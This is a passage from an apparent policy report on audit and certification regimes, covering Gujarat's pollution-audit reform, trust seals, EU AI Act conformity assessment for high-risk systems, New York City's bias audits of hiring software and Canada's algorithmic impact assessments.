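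Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked in both halves of the experiment reported more truthfully under the new rules but continued to distort their figures where the plant paid them. So licensing better auditors would not have been enough. The Pentagon's certification programme vets its assessors but lets the contractor choose and pay them.

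Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop relative to how much plants vary. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator could shut them down.

The reformed plants got random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It therefore doesn't show whether the cheapest part would work alone.

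### Untrustworthy websites with trust seals

Audits were mandatory for Gujarat's plants, but security certificates are often voluntary, which raises a different problem. Benjamin Edelman examined it in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). He checked websites carrying a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certifier that the sites themselves paid, against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for spam, malicious downloads and similar abuses.

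About 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of those without one, so a visitor who avoided every site with the seal would have been slightly safer. The Better Business Bureau ran a rival scheme with stricter requirements, and sites that carried its seal were slightly more trustworthy than average.

Edelman's explanation is that dishonest sites have more to gain from looking trustworthy, so they will be keener to buy a seal that is equally easy for everyone to get. The worry about Cyber Essentials is the reverse, that careful firms may be the ones that apply, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is. Which kind of applicant a scheme attracts probably depends on how much harder the assessment is for a bad applicant than for a good one.

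SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured somewhat different things. TRUSTe's seal largely meant that a site had a privacy policy and followed it, even if that policy allowed the site to bombard people with email. Ordinary visitors could hardly have known that. TRUSTe's checks also had problems. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had skipped its promised yearly review in more than 1,000 cases, and TRUSTe settled.

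### Would the same fixes work for security and AI?

Repeat testing is the part of the Gujarat reform that would transfer most easily to SOC 2. Accounting firms already review one another, but reviewers mostly read the files, which a good forger will have put in order. In Gujarat, engineers went back to the chimney and repeated the test. A second accountant could similarly take her own sample of departed employees and check when their accounts closed, since a company should still have those records months later.

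Repeat testing wouldn't need to be frequent to catch an audit mill. Suppose an audit firm has signed 250 reports without running any tests, and somebody independent repeats the work behind a random 1% of all reports. The chance of picking at least one of the 250 is 92%. Audit mills are easy to catch this way because they make money by signing many reports. Repeat testing would do much less about an accountant who invents the results of a single report as a favour to an old client, because that report would have only a 1% chance of being picked.

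Central payment is harder to arrange for SOC 2, which developed between private buyers and sellers, than it was in Gujarat, where a regulator could set the fee and assign the auditors. The AICPA or a group of large buyers could in principle run a pool, but companies might switch to another certificate that let them keep choosing their own auditors. Customers would also need to read the honest reports, because a software company has little reason to fix an exception that no customer will notice. Gujarat's worst polluters reduced their pollution with a regulator watching.

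Repeat testing is easier with AI models than with smoke in one respect, because a second team can give the same questions to exactly the same version of a model, provided the developer has kept that version and grants the same access. Gujarat's methods should carry over fairly well to narrow claims, such as the share of critically ill patients that a triage model places low in the queue.

Changes to how auditors are paid carry over less well to tests for dangerous abilities. If a second team gets a model to plan a cyberattack and the first team could not, the first team may have been dishonest, or honest but less skilled at elicitation. Paying auditors differently deals with dishonesty. It helps with lack of skill only if the money buys more time and expertise, or if auditors lose pay when somebody later finds what they missed. A bonus for every danger found would instead tempt auditors to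 exaggerate.

Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had enough for hundreds of plants, but few teams can test the most advanced AI models, and developers can be selective about which ones they let in. A central fund could pay those teams without assigning them at random. They would still depend on the developer for access to the model, even where assessors work inside the company. A team that expects to need access again has some reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

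## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Before a high-risk AI system is sold or used, the EU AI Act requires its provider to complete a conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that the system meets the Act's legal requirements. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system and sells or uses it under its own name. For most high-risk systems, the provider itself decides whether the system passes. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its high-risk duties, including conformity assessment, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

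### Which systems are high-risk

A system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must be assessed by an outside body under one of the EU laws in Annex I. Annex I includes the laws on lifts, toys and medical devices.

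Providers can exempt some Annex III systems themselves. A tool that only converts CVs to a common format does a narrow procedural task, so its provider could conclude that it isn't high-risk. The provider must write down its reasons and register the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, so the public entry no longer has to summarise those reasons. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment. The exemption doesn't cover any system that profiles people, such as a tool that scores job applicants.

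High-risk systems must meet Articles 9 to 15, and their providers need a quality management system under Article 17.

| Article | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and rights; test the system before launch against thresholds set in advance |
| 10 | Data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data with as few errors as possible, and look for bias |
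| 11 | Technical documentation | Write a file that demonstrates compliance |
| 12 | Logs | Build the system to record events automatically |
| 13 | Information for users | Supply instructions that explain what the system can and can't do |
| 14 | Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, overrule and stop it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each, and declare the accuracy |
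| 17 | Quality management | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring and incidents |

None of these articles sets a numerical requirement like the 14-day update deadline in Cyber Essentials. Article 8, reproduced with the others in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires providers to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art. This flexibility makes sense because one accuracy figure could hardly suit both exam marking and border control, but it leaves each provider to decide what level of performance is sufficient.

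### A company assesses its own CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applicants on their CVs, and recruiters interview the highest scorers. Annex III covers tools that filter job applications, so the company must follow the internal-control procedure. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out three checks, all of which the company makes itself.

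The provider starts by checking its quality management system against Article 17. It might find that it has a procedure for testing new versions but nobody responsible for handling customers' reports of errors.

Next, the company compares its technical file with the requirements. The file describes the design, the training data and the oversight measures, gives the reasons for choosing the performance measures, and includes signed and dated test reports. If the company trained the tool on hiring decisions from three banks and plans to sell it to hospitals, an honest reviewer would object under Article 10 and ask for better data.

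Finally, the company checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the file. If the file says that engineers test each version on 5,000 CVs the model has never seen, somebody should check the release log to see whether they tested the latest one. This step comes closest to comparing the paperwork with what people did, but a company eager to launch has little reason to check carefully.

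The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes sole responsibility for stating that the tool complies. It adds the CE marking and registers itself and the tool in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to read the file before the first sale, but the company must keep it for ten years.

The CE marking on the CV tool is the provider's own claim that the system conforms, though a buyer could easily mistake it for outside approval. The Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines it as a marking by which a provider "indicates" that its system conforms. If an outside assessor took part, its identification number follows the marking.

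The database may prove more useful than the marking. For most systems it will include the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy. A researcher with access to the system could compare the declared figure with her own results without needing the company's file.

### When an outside body takes part

Notified bodies are the Act's outside assessors, organisations that a national authority has approved and reported to the European Commission. Whether a system needs one often depends on harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The Commission can issue common specifications as a substitute. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the rules for Annex III systems, and the July amendments (the Digital Omnibus) give the current rules for products.

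| System | Procedure | Notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, every area except biometrics | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Only under Annex VII |
| Biometrics, where no standards or specifications exist, or the provider has not fully applied them | Annex VII | Yes |
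| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as lifts and medical devices | The product law's own procedure, plus the AI requirements | Usually |
| Systems that fall under both Annex III and Annex I, Section A | The product law's own procedure | Usually |
| Products under Annex I, Section B, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery | Rules in each sector's own laws | Depends on the sector |

If the Commission has published a biometrics standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part. A market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems meant for use by police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions.

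Summaries often oversimplify these rules. According to INNOQ's *Article 43*, biometric identification systems and regulated products need a notified body under Annex VII, but biometrics providers that have applied the standards in full don't need one. Regulated products follow the procedures in their own laws, some of which let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. To keep that option, the manufacturer must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The maker of the CV tool can't choose Annex VII. It could pay for a private audit but would still have to complete internal control.

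The overlap matters for the hospital triage model from the start of this report. Annex III covers emergency triage, and if only Annex III applied, the vendor could do its own assessment. But the model is probably also a medical device, and if the device law requires a notified body, the vendor must follow that law's procedure.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes a much more demanding review than internal control. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, with full access to the training and test data where relevant. It can demand more evidence, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can refuse a certificate, and if the training data were at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may retest the system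 during those audits.

Even so, a system could pass without any outsider having run it, because the notified body has to run its own tests only if the provider's tests leave it unsatisfied. It can inspect the trained model only after all other reasonable means of verifying conformity have failed. The provider also normally chooses and pays the notified body, as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors.

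### Where a document is enough

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The CV company could file a screenshot of the button that changes a score, a manual page on automation bias and a training video. These would probably complete the procedure, but the evidence would still be at the documented grade.

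To reach the tested grade, the company could plant errors in a willing customer's queue, as the hospital could with its triage nurses. If the recruiters caught 12 of 40 strong applications that had been given wrongly low scores, their catch rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 45%. The Act sets no minimum catch rate, but it would be hard to call oversight effective with that result.

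Such a test is harder because the provider completes its assessment before launch, when it may have no customers, and the people who will oversee the system work for those customers. The Act requires a deployer, an organisation that uses the system, to assign competent people to this work, but the provider's assessment can't show how those particular people will behave.

For accuracy, the Act comes closer to demanding a test result, because Article 15 requires the provider to declare a figure, and the company has to measure something to get one. It still chooses what to measure. Suppose it has 1,000 old applications, of which experienced recruiters judged 100 suitable:

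| | Rejects everybody | Finds most suitable applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants put forward | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Unsuitable applicants put forward | 0 of 900 | 120 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |

The useless tool has the higher accuracy. An employer would learn more from knowing that the useful tool finds 80% of suitable applicants and that 40% of those it puts forward are suitable. The technical file has to explain why the chosen measures are appropriate, but under internal control the company judges its own explanation.

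### An emotion-recognition system that passed

There are no completed legal assessments to examine. The closest thing to a trial run is *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026), by a team in Graz, Austria. The team assessed software for *RIOT*, an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's expression and the film changes in response. They used the AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

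Nobody was still maintaining the original software, so the team rebuilt its model from the published documentation. They assessed this baseline, fixed the problems they found, and assessed the improved version.

The baseline sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and got about 54% of the validation images right. Further testing showed that it barely favored one emotion over the others, which the accuracy figures had not revealed. Its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, compared with 25% for a model that rates all four emotions equally likely. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is 1.39.

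The researchers conclude that the baseline was not dependable. They may be right, but its low confidence is weaker evidence for this than they suggest. The baseline's accuracy is 54% whatever its confidence. Confidence matters when somebody relies on it, for example to send doubtful cases to a person. The baseline's training method also rewarded the direction of its outputs and ignored their size, which may have kept its confidence low. And 54% was below the 60% minimum that the team applied to the improved model, so a careful reader of the documents could have failed the baseline without further testing.

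The team found a bigger problem when answering the catalogue's fairness questions. The original images came with no information about age, race or gender, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well across these groups. The team used software to label the faces and found that white and middle-aged people dominated. They then added another image collection, simulated head coverings and poor lighting, and built a larger model.

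The improved model reached 68% accuracy and 79% confidence on its test images, and the team passed it on reliability and fairness. If the 79% is an average over all predictions, the model went from being underconfident to being about ten points overconfident. The team counted the rise in confidence as an improvement.

The fairness pass is also open to question. The model was right for only 45.6% of faces of people aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68% for the younger age groups. The team couldn't find more training images of older people and noted that older people were not the installation's main audience. They said anyone using the model for another purpose would have to fix the problem before certification. Accepting this gap was reasonable for an art installation, and the team reported it openly, but a company selling the same model could also accept it and advertise only the pass.

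The study could not establish that the system was trustworthy as a whole, because the team ran out of time to assess the other four dimensions, some of which also carried medium risk. The pass therefore includes no assessment of human control. The study also could not establish legal compliance, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. The Act treats emotion recognition as biometrics, so until suitable standards or common specifications exist, a real provider would have to go to a notified body and could not self-certify.

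### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Some companies will already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning how the organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities, reviews results and corrects problems. An auditor might confirm that the CV company has a procedure for choosing accuracy thresholds and that managers review it every year. A buyer could not tell from the certificate how many suitable applicants the tool misses, because tools from the same certified company could differ in quality.

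Certification bodies also need different skills to audit management systems than to certify products. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that separate standards cover the bodies that do each job. Accreditation for management systems alone does not show that a body can assess a technical system. Europe's accreditation bodies prefer the product standard for work under Annex VII, because the assessor has to examine the AI system's technical documentation as well as the management system.

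A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has probably done some of the work that Article 17 requires, but the certificate doesn't replace the conformity assessment of each high-risk system.

### Procedures borrowed from product law

Jacobs and his co-authors also criticize, more broadly, the Act's reliance on older product laws. They write in their own names, but they work at Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the assessors and so has an interest in outside assessment.

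Legislators wrote most of these laws without AI in mind. Some procedures examine the product but not the organisation behind it. That may work well for a pressure vessel, since an assessor can inspect the design and the factory can make identical copies. But an AI system may keep learning after launch or fail in ways that nobody predicted. Jacobs and colleagues therefore argue that assessors must also examine how the company notices and handles changes, and must keep checking after launch.

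They also find a gap in how the Act classifies products. An AI safety component in a product counts as high-risk only if the product law requires outside assessment, so an exemption from that assessment can also remove all the AI duties. Their example is custom-made medical software whose errors could kill a patient. Device law puts it in the highest risk class but exempts it from outside assessment because it is custom-made and not implanted. Articles 9 to 15 would then not apply to the software's AI, unless the AI qualified as high-risk through Annex III. This is their most convincing point, because the exemption has nothing to do with how dangerous the AI is.

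Another of their criticisms no longer applies. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have added a check of the quality management system for AI in products but dropped the explicit check of the technical documentation. Some systems could have passed without anyone examining the AI itself. The final law, adopted nine days before their article appeared, requires both checks and adds the periodic audits from Annex VII.

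Their objection to internal control still holds. The CV company has to check its quality management system once, and Annex VI has no equivalent of the later audits. The company must monitor the tool after launch, but no outsider visits on a schedule to check that it does.

### The case for self-assessment

The Act's recitals, which give the reasons for its rules, defend self-assessment as a starting point. Existing certifiers mostly know product safety, and the risk that a machine might crush a hand is different in kind from the risk that a tool might unfairly reject an applicant. The company that built the CV tool knows its data and its past failures, which an outsider might need weeks to learn. A company that releases a new version every few months might also have to pay for repeated outside assessments.

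There may also be too few assessors. In its Omnibus proposal, the European Commission reported delays in designating conformity assessment bodies. The final law temporarily lets certain notified bodies from product sectors assess AI in those products, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. Suddenly requiring third-party assessment for every Annex III system could cause the kind of shortage that threatened the Pentagon's certification programme.

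Self-assessment also relies on national authorities to catch bad systems later. They can demand the technical file, investigate and order a system off the market. Most breaches of a provider's duties carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for smaller companies the lower of the two is the limit. A company with a turnover of €5 million faces a fine of at most €150,000. If honest testing would cost it €100,000, skipping the tests would save money unless the chance of the maximum fine were above two thirds. The company would probably worry more about losing the right to sell its main product than about the fine.

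Authorities also have to find out that something is wrong. A rejected applicant cannot know how the tool scored everyone else, so complaints are likely to be a poor guide to which hiring tools are faulty.

Self-assessment is reasonable for the first few years if someone checks how well it works. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to other Annex III areas, but must first consider how effective internal control has been and whether there are enough assessors. Authorities could give it evidence of that effectiveness by retesting a random sample of self-assessed systems. If they investigate only after complaints, the Commission will learn about the worst cases but not how often systems pass when they should have failed.

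### The new dates and the missing standards

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to two fixed dates. Annex III systems, which originally had until 2 August 2026, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in Annex I products must comply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

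Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. If the CV company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without an assessment. This spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch just before the deadline and leave the design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

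A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, is responsible for the standards and missed its original deadline. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) still said the delay would allow time for the standards to be published. A working paper from the Council of the EU notes that the standards are voluntary and that the Commission is preparing guidelines for use until they are available. A company can therefore comply without the standards, but it has to work out for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

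Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming the system meets the requirements the standard covers. How much a standard improves the gate depends on what it requires. It could specify a test and a threshold, or it could tell the provider to choose a threshold and justify it, which would add little to the Act. For biometrics, standards would also reduce outside checking, because a provider that applied them in full could avoid assessment by a notified body.

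### When a change requires a new assessment

A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Here is how the rule would probably apply to the CV tool:

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
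| A clearer layout for the results page | No, if recruiters can still oversee the tool as before |
| Monthly retraining within limits set out in the original file | No |
| A different language model underneath, which the file did not plan for | Yes, if it affects accuracy or another requirement |
| Use for deciding which employees to make redundant | Yes, because the purpose has changed |

If a customer makes the last change on its own, the customer becomes the provider and must complete the assessment. The original company must then normally supply the documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing.

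Under Annex VII, the provider must report changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they require a new assessment. Under internal control, the provider makes that decision alone. The provider also wrote the original file, so it can reduce the number of future assessments by describing its planned changes broadly.

Small changes from planned retraining can add up to a large one. Suppose the file allows the company to retrain the CV tool every month on its customers' latest hiring decisions, and each round reduces the share of women among the top scorers by a relative 2%. A share that started at 40% would fall to about 25% in two years, although no single month's change would look alarming. The company could catch this by comparing each new version with the one it originally assessed, and by stating in the file how far the share may move before the company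 has to repeat the assessment.

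## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

New York City began enforcing an audit requirement for hiring software in July 2023, more than four years before the EU's duties for such tools are due to start. Local Law 144 bars an employer from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

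### Which tools need an audit

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, rank or sort people who have applied for a job or are being considered for promotion. It applies to early screening as well as the final decision, according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). It doesn't cover software that searches a CV database for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't applied yet.

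The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this phrase to cases where an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

Suppose a bank decides whom to interview by giving the software's score a weight of 40%, a recruiter's rating 30% and a writing sample 30%. The bank needs an audit because the score counts more than any other factor. If it changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, it no longer needs one, as long as it never uses the score to overrule anyone. The same software is still scoring the same applicants. Outsiders can't see the weights, and many offices probably don't use weights at all but have a recruiter start at the top of a ranked list.

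### The audit and the notice

The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop or distribute the tool. DCWP does not approve auditors, and the employer can choose and pay its own.

The auditor works from records of the tool's past decisions. An employer using a tool for the first time has no records of its own, so it may use other employers' records or test data. DCWP has set no requirements for test data, except that the published summary must explain where the data came from. The audit before a tool's first use, which serves as the launch gate, can therefore rest on the weakest evidence.

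Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, but a general notice on the careers page is enough. Applicants can request another selection process, but the rule does not require the employer to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates this provision by describing it as a right to "opt out."

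### A ratio with no pass mark

The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is the share of its applicants that the tool selects, divided by the same share for the most selected group. If the tool selects 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in the most selected group, the first group's ratio is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women and white men.

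American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and may lead to an investigation. Local Law 144 has no such threshold, and DCWP confirms that the law does not require any specific action in response to the results.

One worked example in DCWP's rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". It scores 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, because the law requires only the audit, the summary and the notice. The employer might still be breaking other anti-discrimination laws, but someone would have to bring a separate case.

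A fixed threshold can be misleading because large gaps can appear by chance when groups are small. If a tool treated two groups alike, a gap of at least ten percentage points would still appear about one time in six with 100 applicants in each group, but almost never with 1,000 in each. The summary must give the number of applicants, so a reader who knows statistics could work this out, but most job seekers won't.

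### What a good ratio can hide

The required calculation leaves out age and disability. The auditor may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Nor does the ratio measure accuracy, which matters for fairness as well as for the employer. In this invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply to each of three employers, and 50 people in each group are suitable:

| How the tool selects | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
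|---|---|---|---|
| Picks only suitable people, but misses some women | 50, all suitable | 40, all suitable | 0.80 |
| Picks at random | 40, of whom 20 suitable | 40, of whom 20 suitable | 1.00 |
| Judges men well and picks women at random | 40, all suitable | 40, of whom 20 suitable | 1.00 |

The third tool has a perfect ratio, yet it selects 80% of the suitable men and only 40% of the suitable women. A suitable woman would have a much better chance of being selected by the first tool, which has the worst ratio.

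An employer can also dilute a bad result by relying on an audit that pools several employers' records, which the rule allows if the employer contributes its own. Suppose a firm's tool selects 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.5. Nine other firms with the same numbers of applicants each select 40 women and 40 men. The pooled rates are 38% and 40%, so all ten firms can publish a ratio of 0.95.

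### What 155 students could find

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the best-known attempt to check whether employers were following the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, many of which had hired Cornell graduates. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

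The students found 18 audits and 13 notices, including 14 audits and 12 notices from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent only to applicants.

About 95% of the employers had no published audit, but that doesn't show they were breaking the law. An employer without one may not use such a tool at all, or may have correctly decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, wrong about its exemption, or hiding a bad result. Its careers page looks the same in every case. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is complying because they don't know whether the law applies to it.

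The share of covered employers that published an audit is very uncertain because it depends on how many of the 267 employers had a covered tool. If 10% did, the 14 audits would mean that about half of them had published one, but if 60% did, only about 9% had. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and they may all have been right. One employer elsewhere in the study published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

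### The missing bad results

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. One audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a tool violates the rule of thumb if any of them is low, so nine low ratios could come from one tool or from several. But selective publication probably explains much of the difference, because the law gives employers a reason to hide bad results. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for a single violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff in a discrimination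 suit that costs the employer far more. An employer that doesn't publish is also unlikely to pay any penalty, since the city would first have to discover that it uses a covered tool.

Employers also left 20% of the ratios out of the audits because the groups were too small, and most of the omissions affected indigenous people. Omitting small groups is statistically defensible for one small employer, but it means that the groups with the fewest applicants may never learn how these tools treat them.

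### What the Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's elected auditor, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Their firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account is the more careful one because it specifies that the 17 are potential violations, so one company could account for several.

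All 32 companies had already published an audit, because DCWP took their names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department had therefore checked the employers that were most visibly trying to comply. It had not used its own enforcement workbook for these checks or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. The department's commissioner at the time had told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to fill the gap.

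DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received only two about these tools in the two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 line by posing as complainants, 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

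The phone line needed fixing, but that probably does little to explain why DCWP received so few complaints. Even if both complaints came by phone and three quarters of real calls were also misrouted, only about eight people would have called in two years. The bigger obstacle is that rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which applicants are unlikely to know if the employer gave no notice.

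### The city's reply and what has changed

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Its claim about compliance is weak, since it had hardly looked beyond companies with published audits. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

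Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP rejected the Comptroller's recommendations to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, and fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These recommendations were the most likely to uncover employers that had published nothing. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving DCWP no proactive investigatory powers, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP is allowed to look for violations on its own initiative and rarely does.

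A lack of resources is now a weaker excuse. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its current commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, which would include the bias audit law.

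New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP, with an online portal for complaints. The portal would be easier to use than the 311 line, but complaints would still depend on applicants noticing software they can't see.

### Was it a useful first step?

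*Null Compliance* criticizes the law but suggests that its most likely benefit is prompting employers to measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. There is limited evidence for this, as one employer told the researchers it had stopped using the tools for New York jobs in order to comply. It is unclear whether that helped applicants, because nobody audits the human reviewers who replaced the software. Jacob Metcalf, one of the study's authors, also values the law as a lesson for other legislators. "We now know more of the failure points," he said, as quoted in NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

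The law helped create an audit market. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit company, Eticas, built for this law. But the required calculation is simple enough for a spreadsheet. The harder matters are how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city's rules leave these to the auditor, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. An employer that wants only to satisfy the law can pay for the calculation alone. Unlike Gujarat's factories, it doesn't need a lenient auditor if it can keep an honest result to itself.

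The claim that the law created useful data is weaker. The students found 18 audits but only 13 different reports, because some employers had published the same report as their vendor. Nobody collects the audits centrally, and employers with bad results had reason not to publish them, so the published ratios can't be used to estimate how biased hiring tools are or whether they are improving.

The researchers would extend the law to any system that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. They would also put all the audits in one public repository, and they suggest that an improved law could set a minimum ratio. The wider coverage should come first, because a minimum ratio on its own would give employers with poor results even more reason to claim an exemption. An easier first step would be to require every employer that uses scoring software but considers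 itself exempt to register that claim and its reasons. The EU will require much the same of providers that exempt their own hiring tools. DCWP could then check a random sample of the claims by asking to see how recruiters use the scores.

Other states have borrowed from New York's law but not its audit requirement. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no bias audits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so employers have some reason to test and to present the results if they are good. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in covered employment decisions. Employers must tell employees about the AI but don't have to measure its effect, so an applicant who suspects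 bias has no published impact ratio to start from.

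## Government questionnaires before launch in Canada and the United States

Canada's federal departments must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch software that makes or supports decisions about people. American agencies must test their riskiest AI systems and assess their effects, or stop using them. In both countries, the department or agency that wants the system also completes the assessment.

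### Canada's 106 questions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments across the federal government to assess automated systems before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits this duty to administrative decisions, meaning those that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. For example, a department needs an assessment for a model that recommends refusing a visa, but usually not for one that sorts the office's email.

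The current questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information, account for up to 55 points, and questions about the effects on people's rights, health and income account for up to 52. The remaining 62 points come from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

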